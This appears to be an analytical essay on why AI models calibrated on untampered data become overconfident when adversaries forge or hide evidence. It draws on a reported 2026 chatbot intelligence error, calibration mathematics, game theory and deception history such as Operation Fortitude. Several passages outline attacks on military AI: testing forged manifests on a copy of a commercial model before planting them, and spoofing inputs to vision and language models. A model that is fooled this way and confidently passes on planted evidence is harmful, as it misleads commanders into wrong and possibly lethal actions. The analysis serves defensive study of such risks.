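# Overconfidence in AI models when an adversary hides or fabricates the evidence

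## Calibration, denial and deception: the basic ideas

Military staffs and intelligence agencies now use AI models to read reports, label images and compare plans. Their users need to know how far to trust each answer. A common check is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right over many answers. Testers usually check this on questions where nobody has tampered with the evidence. In war, opponents routinely tamper with it, and a model that passed the test may then give high confidence to false claims.

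In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) recounts it in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. A Special Operations Command analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and drew a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board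 when officials examined the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

The story rests on four unnamed sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one (Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). A Defense Department official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports. Three senators have asked for inspector general investigations, but nothing they released independently establishes the failure (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before (The Maritime Executive, *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*).

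Nobody has reported that an adversary deceived the chatbot, for example with a forged manifest or false radio traffic. In the story, the chatbot got the cargo wrong and an analyst missed the error. The case is still relevant because it shows how a military with no single standard for verifying AI output reacted to a confident false report. An adversary who could cause such a report on purpose might get the same reaction, at a time he chose.

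### Measuring confidence against accuracy

A forecaster who makes 100 forecasts at 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if about 80 of them come true, and overconfident if only 60 do. The count also depends on luck. If the forecasts are independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually get between 72 and 88 right, so a count of 76 is no evidence of miscalibration.

To put this in a formula, let N be the number of claims, let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to claim i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The calibration gap is average confidence minus accuracy:

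Calibration gap = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

If a model's average confidence in 100 statements is 0.80 and 60 of them are true, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.80 − 0.60, or 20 percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

The gap has a blind spot, which is that errors in opposite directions cancel. A model can be far too sure of some claims and far too timid about others, and still come out at zero. Expected calibration error deals with this by sorting the claims into bins of similar confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each bin. If bin k holds nₖ claims, with average confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

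Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) |cₖ − aₖ|

However, the figure depends somewhat on how the tester draws the bins. With few questions in each bin, chance alone will also push it above zero.

Neither number tells us whether the model knows much. A forecaster who has learned only that 80% of claims of some kind are true can say 80% every time and be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards knowledge as well as calibration. It is the average squared miss, so lower is better:

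Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here are four invented forecasters, with 100 claims each.

| Forecasts and results | Calibration gap | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 claims at 80%, 80 true | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100 claims at 80%, 60 true | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 50 claims at 90%, 35 true; 50 claims at 70%, 45 true | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 50 claims at 96%, 48 true; 50 claims at 64%, 32 true | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

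Answering 50% to every question always gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the score of the forecaster who said 80% and was right 60 times. The forecaster in the bottom row is no better calibrated than the one in the top row but is more useful, since a commander with one boarding team has to choose which ship to send it to, and a forecast of 80% for every ship doesn't help with that choice. Squaring also penalizes confident errors more heavily. A false claim at 60% adds 0.36 to the sum, while one at 99% adds 0.98.

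### A stated probability and a firm recommendation

All of this requires a stated probability, and models often give none. Schuler's account of the Chinese ship includes no probability. The commanders received a flat statement about the cargo, and readers decided for themselves how confident to be in it. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

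A recommendation also implies a probability. Suppose stopping the ship has a benefit G if the cargo is as reported and does harm L if it is not, both compared with leaving the ship alone. Stopping it makes sense only if the probability p that the cargo is as reported satisfies pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). If a mistaken boarding would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good, a recommendation to board makes sense only if p is above 90%.

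The figure is only a lower bound, and it assumes that the adviser has weighed the same stakes as the commander. A chatbot answering a question about a manifest has probably not weighed any. Still, at least with these stakes, an adviser who says "probably, 70%" and then recommends the boarding without reservation is being inconsistent, and a test that scores only the stated number will miss the recommendation.

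Both kinds of output can come from one system. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an illustrative case in which analysts ask such a system for targets and it returns a ranked list, with a confidence level, sourcing and an estimate of collateral damage for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. The confidence level is part of the target list, and by the time an officer is comparing munitions, they may no longer be considering whether the target was correctly identified.

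### Hiding the real and showing the false

Denial means keeping true evidence from an opponent through secrecy, camouflage, or careful timing. A tank battalion practices denial when it parks under netting and moves only when the opponent's satellites are not overhead. Deception means giving the opponent false or misleading evidence so that he believes and does what the deceiver wants. The same battalion practices deception when it sets up inflatable tanks in a field twenty kilometers away, hoping the opponent will shell the field. Misleading evidence can also be real, as when a unit lets the opponent watch an actual bridging exercise on a river it does not intend to cross.

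Scholars distinguish denial from deception in different ways, and the National Research Council's *A Broader Concept of Deception* (1991) collects several of their attempts. Barton Whaley, who studied cases from war and stage magic, held that every deception combines dissimulation, which hides what is real, with simulation, which shows what is false. On that view, denial is one half of deception. The inflatable tanks and the netting that hides the real ones do depend on each other, since an opponent who can see both sets of tanks will become suspicious. Whaley also ranked every way of hiding as more effective than every way of showing. That ranking is his own judgment, and the council left open whether other people could apply his categories reliably.

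Daniel and Herbig distinguished two kinds of deception that affect confidence differently. Ambiguity-increasing deception confuses the target, so a well-calibrated model should report low confidence, which doesn't help the user but accurately reflects the uncertainty. Ambiguity-decreasing deception makes one wrong answer more attractive, and the model's confidence rises as its answer gets worse. Anyone who treats high confidence as a sign of safety should worry about this second kind.

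A deceiver can strengthen a target's belief in a wrong answer more easily by knowing what the target finds convincing. The National Research Council recounts a scheme that goes back to James Angleton, a senior and controversial CIA officer. An enemy agent posing as an informant feeds the target false information, and a mole inside the target's own service reports how it was received. The deceiver can then adjust the next delivery. Against a language model, the mole may be unnecessary. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", a remark that Ornedo repeats. If that is roughly right, an adversary can buy access to a model closely related to the analyst's chatbot and test a forged document on it before planting it.

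Evidence can also be missing when no adversary has hidden it. On February 28, 2026, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a preliminary US assessment that intelligence maps still failed to show the building's conversion to civilian use, long after it had stopped being part of a military base. It is unclear whether AI played any role, and officials thought human error was the likelier cause. On this account, the maps were out of date and nobody had hidden the school. A model may have no way to tell whether information is outdated or has been hidden, and it would be a mistake to blame the enemy for every confident error in wartime.

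### Where the models sit in 2026

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, a software platform from the data company Palantir that grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it as a single map-based interface that combines drone video, radar, signals intelligence, documents and other data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and has drawn on significantly more since. Computer-vision models search the video for possible targets and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can then compare the aircraft or missiles within reach and order the strike without leaving the platform. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. It estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, assuming Palantir's claims about growth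 are accurate.

A former Maven technology chief, cited by CSIS, said that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time, and that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Other tools let users upload their own documents and ask questions about them. Anthropic's Claude filled this role until the company fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Klare reports that OpenAI and others have been taking its place.

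These tools have spread quickly. All US combatant commands now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgets. A separate portal, GenAI.mil, offers chatbots from Google, OpenAI and xAI. NATO (2026) announced that its own Maven reached full technical operational capability in June, is cleared to run on the alliance's classified network, and supports models from Mistral and Meta.

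An adversary can therefore mislead these systems in at least two ways, by planting a document for a chatbot to read or an object for a camera to see. The object can also mislead a language model that summarizes the vision model's detections. For example, a vision model may mistake an inflatable tank for a real one, and the language model may then report enemy armor. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list misleading inputs of this sort, such as spoofed sensor data, among the ways these systems could fail, based on experiments with frontier models rather than known battlefield cases.

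### The question

Suppose testers give a model ten thousand questions about cargoes and troop movements, along with the documents needed to answer them, and 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence prove true. These are open data, meaning that nobody arranged the documents to fool their readers. Now suppose a shipper with something to hide forges a manifest, and the model reads it and again reports 80% confidence.

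The 80% was an average over documents that no shipper had forged, whereas the forger picked this manifest because he expected it to work. A calibration score earned on open data may therefore not hold once someone is choosing the evidence. The model has presumably still learned something about weighing documents, and being lied to does not remove that skill.

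## Why calibration on open data does not carry over

A calibration score can change even when nobody is trying to deceive the model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A tester could therefore make the same model look overconfident or underconfident just by choosing the questions. A deceiver interferes with something more basic, how the evidence depends on the truth, and by Bayes' rule that can change how confident the model should be.

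### One report from a source that may be controlled

Suppose a model has to judge whether a ship is carrying weapons components, and that before it reads anything the chance is 50%. A source then reports that the ship is carrying them. Call the claim H and the report R, and assume that an honest source is right 80% of the time, whether or not the components are there. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | R) = P(R | H) P(H) / [P(R | H) P(H) + P(R | not H) P(not H)]

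= (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

So the right confidence is 80%. A model trained on thousands of honest reports like this could learn that figure without anyone teaching it the formula, and it would be calibrated on those reports.

Now let d be the probability that a deceiver controls the source. Assume that he knows what is on the ship and always reports the opposite. The two likelihoods become

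P(R | H) = (1 − d) × 0.8

P(R | not H) = (1 − d) × 0.2 + d

They add up to 1, so with even prior odds the answer is simply

P(H | R) = 0.8 × (1 − d)

| Probability d that the source is controlled | Confidence the report supports | Calibration gap of a model that still says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 72% | 8 points |
| 0.2 | 64% | 16 points |
| 0.3 | 56% | 24 points |
| 0.375 | 50% | 30 points |
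| 0.5 | 40% | 40 points |

At d = 0.375 the report is worthless, even though the source is still more likely to be honest than not. Above that, the report is evidence against its own claim. Once d passes about 0.19, a model that ignores the possibility of deception and keeps saying 80% has a worse Brier score than one that always answers 50%.

The formula contains two numbers, and a test on open data measures only one of them. Testing on ten thousand more honest manifests would give a more precise estimate of the 0.8 but no information about d, because the testers set d to zero when they chose the documents. Calibration depends on both the model and the source of evidence, so it makes little sense to call a model calibrated without naming the source.

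Always reporting the opposite of the truth is a crude way to deceive, and a smuggler is more likely to file a clean manifest whatever is on board. If d is 0.3 and the controlled source always says "machine parts", a manifest that says so supports about 66% confidence that the cargo is innocent, and this figure never drops below the prior 50%, however high d is. A manifest that lists weapons components can only have come from an honest source, so it still supports 80% confidence that they are on board. How much to discount a report therefore depends on both how likely it is that an adversary controls the source and what he would want the reader to believe.

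It might seem that an analyst facing a high d could just read the reports backwards. That works only until the deceiver notices. If d is 0.5, he can tell the truth one time in five, and the source as a whole will then be right exactly half the time, which leaves nothing to read in either direction. (All these figures are for a single report. Several reports with one origin may deserve hardly more confidence than one.)

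### Shifts that nobody chose

Machine-learning researchers have long studied a milder problem, distribution shift, in which the data a model meets in use differ from the data it was tested on. The classic study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), tested neural networks that classify images, text and online ads on increasingly altered inputs. The researchers distorted the larger image sets in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. One method they tested, temperature scaling, rescales a model's confidence until it matches accuracy on a set of held-out examples. It worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error grew markedly as the distortion increased. The researchers also gave non-digit images to classifiers trained on handwritten digits, and most methods still produced confident answers.

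Those networks were small by today's standards, but the problem persists. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a way to train a language model on math problems to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The gains carried over to science and trivia questions, though not completely. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee that does not hold when the test data differ from the calibration data. One version of the method did well on familiar data but did worse than the model's raw token probabilities when moved from one set of math problems to another. Another version held up better, with a calibration error of 0.08 after a change of language, against 0.14 for the raw probabilities.

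Calibration can sometimes transfer. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested a program that watches a coding agent at work and predicts whether it will succeed, using agents the program had not been trained on. The test covered ten agents, with two kinds of prediction for each. When Cao applied one fixed predictor to pairs of unfamiliar agents, the calibration gaps within a pair typically differed by only two to four percentage points. However, two combinations of agent and prediction type had persistent gaps of about 14 and 11 points. Neither gap reappeared on a second benchmark, so they may not hold for those agents in general.

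A company that picks one of those agents for ordinary reasons will probably be fine, but an opponent who can try all of them will pick the one with the 14-point gap. The user therefore needs to know the worst case the opponent can find, and the average case is a poor guide to it. Suppose only one forged manifest in twenty would fool a given model. A forger who writes a single manifest has a 5% chance of success. If he can test drafts on a copy of the model, and each draft is an independent try, he has a 64% chance of finding one that works among twenty drafts and a 95% chance among sixty. The copy only has to be similar enough for the trick to carry over, so a commercial product may be sufficient when the target is one of the military chatbots described earlier that closely copy commercial products.

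Forgery differs from ordinary shift in two other ways. First, ordinary shift often leaves signs, such as blurred pictures or an unfamiliar language, and a good model can lower its confidence when they appear. A forger tries to leave no such signs, and the better he is, the more his manifest resembles the thousands of honest ones on which the model was scored. Second, testers can deal with an ordinary shift by collecting some of the new data and recalibrating. If they do the same with forgeries, the forger may well change his method.

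### A source that stays honest until it matters

So far d has been a fixed number. But a deceiver who controls a source can decide report by report whether to lie, and each lie may expose the source. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models when to take that risk. It treats double agents, cracked codes and new weapons as one problem, because a government usually cannot use any of them for surprise without risking that the opponent discovers it. In the model, the best policy is to hold the resource back until the stakes reach a threshold, and then use it. For a double agent, holding back means continuing to send accurate reports.

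Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, later restated the model for computer attacks and noted that the question is analogous to when to use a double agent. Let P be the chance that an unused resource survives to the next period, S the chance that it survives being used, and w the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now. If the owner uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold T, let q be the share of periods in which that happens and G the average gain when it does. The resource is then worth

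V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

and the owner picks the T that makes V largest. In their illustration the stakes in each period are the roll of a die, w is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of survival. If an unused resource has only a 10% chance of lasting, the owner should use it at once, even for a 1. If it is certain to last, he should wait for a 4 or better.

Axelrod and Iliev argue that international stakes are much more uneven than the rolls of a die, because the biggest events matter far more than typical ones. Suppose the six faces pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and an unused resource has a 90% chance of lasting. By their formula, the owner should wait for a 16 or a 32, and so use the resource in a third of periods, compared with two thirds for the ordinary die. If the stakes never vary, he gains nothing by waiting. Their example is criminals with stolen credit cards, who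 should exploit them as early and for as long as they can. Common fraud is therefore probably well represented in the data that testers collect, while a state's best source may look honest until the state needs it.

A good record on minor matters is not evidence that a source is honest if a controlled source would have the same record. Suppose again that d is 0.3, and that the controlled source is exactly as accurate as an honest one on minor matters. A hundred correct reports on minor matters then leave d at 0.3, because each is equally likely from either source. The model is right to have 80% confidence in reports on minor matters, but if the deceiver then reports the opposite of the truth on the major one, that report supports only 56%. If one event in fifty is major and the model gives 80% confidence throughout, its calibration gap over all fifty is about half a percentage point, which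 no tester would notice.

A spotless record can be a sign of deception, though people naturally find it reassuring, because a deceiver who knows the truth need not make honest mistakes. If a deceiver is always right on minor matters and honest sources are right 80% of the time, ten correct reports in a row should raise d from 0.3 to about 0.8, since an honest source would manage such a run only about one time in nine. This calculation is fragile because an exceptionally accurate honest source would also explain the run, and analysts rarely know in advance how accurate an honest source can be.

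The timing model has weak points. It assumes that the deceiver can recognize high stakes when they arrive, and that the stakes don't depend on what he does. If he fears losing the source soon, he will use it earlier and on smaller things. Axelrod and Iliev apply their version to four cases, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but they estimate in hindsight how stealthy and durable each resource was, which makes it easier to fit the model to the facts. However, the argument about records depends only on the deceiver preferring to lie about an invasion rather than a fuel delivery.

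Axelrod concluded that national leaders may be overconfident in predicting an opponent "just when the stakes get large", and that better technology for observing opponents may increase the potential for deception. Both conclusions bear on users of AI. Better technology can make deception easier because people stop checking a feed that has always been accurate.

### Can a forecaster stay calibrated against any opponent?

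*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the forecasts fail. This seems to contradict the argument so far, because it suggests that a developer could build the method into a model and stop worrying about deceivers.

The forecaster has to randomize. Suppose he forecasts rain by a fixed rule, and an opponent who knows the rule controls the weather. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. A forecast of 30% is then always followed by rain, and every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster chooses at random between nearby forecasts, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which one he will give.

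The proof in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a later survey, treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster loses whatever the opponent gains. If the opponent had to announce his whole plan in advance, including any coin flips, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and state it, rounded to the nearest tenth, say. Over a long run, these forecasts would match the frequencies to within about the rounding error. By the minimax theorem, a player who moves first and randomizes in a finite game of this kind can secure, on average, as much as he could by moving second. So there must be a randomized method that lets the forecaster do as well without seeing the plan.

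A common complaint about the theorem is that forecasts can be calibrated without being informative, like the unvarying 80% described earlier. Foster and Hart (2023) point out that in a place where it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. Foster and Vohra add a forecaster who alternates between 90% and 10%. He is not calibrated, but his forecasts are more useful than a constant 50% to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The survey also reports a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and would very probably pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it, provided he knows the test.

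This complaint is fair, but a forecaster can gain calibration without throwing information away. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, describe a simple procedure that replaces each forecast with how often the event has happened so far when the forecaster gave that number. If the claims a model gives 80% have come true 56% of the time, the procedure replaces 80% with 56%. This preserves the model's ability to tell one case from another. They also show that calibration has practical value, since a decision-maker who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run, meaning that he could not have done better by systematically treating each 80% forecast as some other number.

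The main obstacle is the lack of reliable feedback. All these methods need a record of what happened after each earlier forecast. A weather forecaster learns the outcome the next day, but an intelligence analyst may wait years or never learn it. CNN could not establish what the Chinese ship was carrying even after the story broke. An adversary who hides a cargo also hides the outcome needed to check the forecast. He may also forge evidence of the outcome, and the procedure will then recalibrate the model to fit the forgery.

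Even with perfect feedback, the guarantee covers only long-run averages, and Axelrod's deceiver exploits this. While the source is honest, the observed frequency and the corrected forecast both stay at 80%. The forecast is corrected only after the source has lied about an important event, which is too late. The survey describes extensions of the theorem in which forecasts must match the frequencies separately on many subsequences, each picked out by a fixed rule applied to the past record. A version for high-stakes events would still need a long series of such events with known outcomes, and few armies experience enough invasions to provide one.

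### A reader who knows the deceiver's strategy

Game theory offers another reason to doubt that manipulation must produce overconfidence. A reader who knows how someone has slanted the evidence can allow for it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can still achieve a good deal against such a reader.

In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, but the judge knows his choice and he must report the result truthfully. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge therefore gives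 each of these 60 a 50% chance of being guilty and convicts them all. She is correctly certain that the other 40 are innocent.

So the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty people, even though the judge's calibration gap is zero. Her confidence averages 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, which is the share of guilty defendants. Her average confidence would match that share under any investigation he might choose. A reader who applies Bayes' rule with the right description of the source cannot be overconfident on average, whatever the sender wants.

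Calibration therefore does not protect the commander from manipulation, although requiring high confidence before acting limits it. Suppose 30 of 100 ships carry weapons components, and an adversary wants as many boarded as possible. If the commander boards only at 90% confidence, the threshold from the earlier example, the adversary can get at most 33 ships boarded, about three of them innocent. If she boards at 50% confidence, the adversary can get up to 60 ships boarded.

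But both assumptions that keep the judge calibrated tend to fail in war. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver sees which signal the sender has chosen, and that the sender cannot distort or conceal the result. A deceiver hides his method and forges results. Suppose the judge believes that the investigation incriminates only one in seven innocent defendants, when it actually incriminates three in seven. She will then give every incriminated defendant a 75% chance of being guilty, although half of them are innocent. Her prior and her arithmetic are correct, so the 25-point gap comes entirely from her wrong model of the source.

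The same goes for the model with the manifest. If it correctly assumed d = 0.3, it would assign 56% and be calibrated despite the deceiver. It doesn't need to know d exactly. In the single-report example only the average value of d matters, so a reader who gives even odds to d = 0 and d = 0.6 should also assign 56%. But the model needs an estimate based on something other than the honest documents on which testers scored it, such as what analysts know about who could have written the manifest and what that person would gain. The estimate can also be too high. A reader who assumes d = 0.3 when every source is honest will assign 56% to claims that are true 80% of the time.

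## How deceivers have kept human analysts confident

National security officials tend to be overconfident even when no one is deceiving them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners and collected 63,130 judgments. A typical question asked for the chance that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50% to every question. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but overconfidence worsened their score by more than this knowledge improved it.

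The officials also tended to believe whatever claim the question contained. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. A deceiver may therefore gain a little belief just by getting analysts to assess his claim.

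These were quick answers to a survey, and finished intelligence may be better. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident, and Friedman suggests that their organization may have overcorrected for the usual overconfidence. Two minutes of reading about earlier groups' overconfidence improved officials' average Brier score to 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not done the reading. But nobody had chosen these questions or forged evidence to fool the officials, so the 33 points are a baseline that a deceiver can add to.

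### How a first impression survives

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, used laboratory psychology to explain how deceivers keep analysts confident. Analysts usually start on a problem early, when they have little evidence and it could mean several things. The less evidence they have, the more their expectations determine what it seems to show. Decision-makers want an interpretation within two or three days, so analysts have to commit to one. That first look has lasting effects. In a 1964 experiment that Heuer cites, people who first saw a blurred image had trouble recognizing it even after it became clearer.

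More information then arrives in small pieces, none strong enough to overturn the analyst's view, so the analyst fits each one into it. American analysts did this before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, according to an official review that Heuer describes. They compared each day's reports with the previous day's and produced assessments in "assembly line fashion", without going back over everything they had. By the time new information arrives, the view is also in writing, and both the analyst and the agency have reasons to defend it.

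Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that an invasion will come at Calais and thinks the only alternative is Normandy. Ten independent reports arrive, each 1.5 times as likely if the target is Normandy as if it is Calais. The first should lower the analyst's confidence in Calais only to 86%, but all ten together should lower it to about 14%. An analyst who dismisses each report as too weak to matter will still be at 90%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether the reports are considered one at a time or all together, so the error comes from ignoring the small change that each report should make.

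A deceiver can also use small steps to make a warning sign look normal. In early 1942 three German warships were trapped in the French port of Brest. The Germans jammed British coastal radar at the same time every day, until the operators blamed the interference on the weather. On February 12 the ships escaped while the radar was jammed. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, a field manual on battlefield deception, cites this as a classic case of conditioning.

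Analysts can explain away contrary evidence that is too strong to overlook. In the Second World War, the British tried to discredit a German agent they had turned, hoping to make their other double agents look more trustworthy by comparison. The Germans would not believe he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved. Impressions can also persist after the evidence for them is discredited. In another experiment that Heuer cites, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received scores unrelated to their answers. Even after the experimenters admitted this, the participants still believed they were good or bad at the task.

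Heuer describes two shortcuts that raise confidence. People tend to accept or reject a report outright, and once they accept it they treat it as fully reliable. A conclusion that requires three independent reports to all be true, each 80% likely, is only about 51% likely to be right, but an analyst who has accepted all three may see no doubt in it. People also put more confidence in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger body with some contradictions. A deceiver who controls most of the channels can supply that consistency. Collecting more information may not help, because experiments generally found that it raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

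Heuer's main conclusion is that reinforcing what a target already believes is far easier than changing the target's mind. A deceiver who reinforces a belief can survive leaks and clumsy details, because the target will explain them away. That same resistance to contrary evidence works against a deceiver who has to change a belief. Heuer advises such a deceiver to open with strong, obvious evidence and follow it quickly with more, since the target may ignore or forget weak hints that arrive first.

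Most of this evidence came from experiments, and Heuer acknowledged that it is hard to prove that a particular bias caused a particular failure. Analysts are also sometimes right to change their minds slowly. An analyst with good grounds for 90% confidence should barely lower it after one weak contrary report, and the experiments don't show how often real analysts were slower to change their minds than the evidence justified.

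### What the historical cases show

Military planners call Heuer's conclusion Magruder's principle, after the Confederate general John Magruder. The U.S. Army manual lists it first among ten maxims of deception. Much of the manual's evidence comes from *Deception Maxims* (1981), a CIA-sponsored study based on Barton Whaley's data on 232 military engagements from 1914 to 1973, in 131 of which one side used deception.

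| Deception plan | Cases | Ended in surprise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted the enemy's preconceptions | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Did not fit them | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 131 | 123 | 94% |

The difference is in the direction Heuer predicts, and it is probably not luck. If the eight failures had fallen at random among the 131 cases, four or more would have landed in the smaller group only about 2% of the time. But the result depends on very few cases. If a historian reclassified two of the four failures in the second row as plans that did fit the enemy's preconceptions, the success rates would be 95% and 89%, a difference that could easily be chance. Plans that went against the enemy's beliefs still worked four times out of five, perhaps because deceivers only tried them when they had unusually good means of persuasion.

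The study's own caveats about sampling are important because successful deceptions make good stories and attract historians, while a failed one may leave little trace beyond an unread file. If deception really worked half the time, and historians recorded every success but only one failure in ten, the record would show a success rate of 91%. Whaley's earlier set of 68 cases has that same rate, and Heuer cites it as confirmation of the psychology. The study's cases very likely overlap with Whaley's, so the two sets don't confirm each other either.

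This problem affects the comparison between the two rows less, because lost failures would inflate both rates. But the comparison also depends on a historian deciding, years later, what the enemy had expected. A historian who knows that an army was surprised may easily conclude that it had been expecting something else.

The manual reports that all 23 deceptions combined with false alarms led to surprise, while only 67% of deceptions without them did. Those figures can't both describe the 131 cases in the table, because without the 23, 100 of the other 108 cases (93%) led to surprise.

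Surprise also does not show that an army was confident, since it may have been sure of the wrong answer or confused and waited too long. These data do not separate the two. Ten of Whaley's cases do suggest how analysts judged what they read. In each, one side obtained detailed plans for an attack before it took place. Five sets of plans were fabricated, and the recipients believed all five. The other five were genuine, and the recipients rejected four. The analysts would have been right more often if they had believed the opposite each time, though ten cases are too few to estimate a general error rate.

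### Operation Fortitude

In the spring of 1944, German commanders knew that the Allies would soon invade France from Britain, and most expected them to land in the Pas-de-Calais, which was the French coast nearest to England and offered the shortest route to Germany. *Fortitude South* points out that Hitler had once planned to cross the Channel by the same route to invade Britain. The Allies had chosen Normandy, but they could read many German coded messages, so they knew what the Germans expected and set out to strengthen that belief.

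*Strategic Deception* (Donovan, 2002) lists three aims for the Allies' Operation Fortitude. The first was to convince the Germans that the Allies would attack Norway. The second was to convince them, once the buildup in southern England became too big to hide, that its target was the Pas-de-Calais. The third was to convince them, once troops were ashore in Normandy, that the landing was a diversion. The third aim was especially clever because it gave the Germans a ready explanation for the landing, which would be the strongest evidence against the Calais story.

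The Allies invented an army group in southeast England, the First United States Army Group, to threaten Calais. They gave it a real commander, George Patton, whom the Germans took seriously. The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* describes pastures full of dummy equipment and waves of meaningless radio traffic. Dyck, in an article for the Warfare History Network, counts 11 nonexistent divisions and 150,000 imaginary men in the group. The real invasion force was farther west, mainly in Devon and Dorset.

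A second phantom force, the Fourth Army in Scotland, threatened Norway. Donovan puts its strength at more than 250,000 men. Its planners mixed real units with invented ones and chose a commander whom German officers knew from his time as an attaché in Berlin. Real ships gathered in the Firth of Forth, and the Royal Air Force occasionally let a high-flying German aircraft through to photograph them.

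Britain controlled the spies Germany could have used to check all this. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, recounts that the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent 21 agents ahead of its planned invasion of Britain in 1940. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself. The British persuaded many captured agents to work for them, and a committee decided what true information each could send. Some of it was out of date, so it built German trust without giving away a real operation. The British meant to save that trust for one large deception at a critical moment, much as Axelrod recommends in his argument about timing.

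The most valuable agent, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol whom the British code-named Garbo, had won the Germans' trust with almost no facts. He told the Abwehr that he was spying in England when he was in Lisbon. Over nine months he sent 39 reports, which he invented using a map, a guidebook and a few reference works. German submarines prepared to intercept a convoy that he had made up. Reports that the reader had no means of checking could therefore build trust, as true reports could.

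Britain then recruited Pujol, codenamed Garbo, and brought him to London, where his network grew to 27 sub-agents, all imaginary. If the Germans found that a report was false, he could blame a sub-agent, drop him, and protect his own reputation. Germany awarded him the Iron Cross. A running score of his accuracy would have been little use to the Abwehr, because he decided who was blamed for each mistake.

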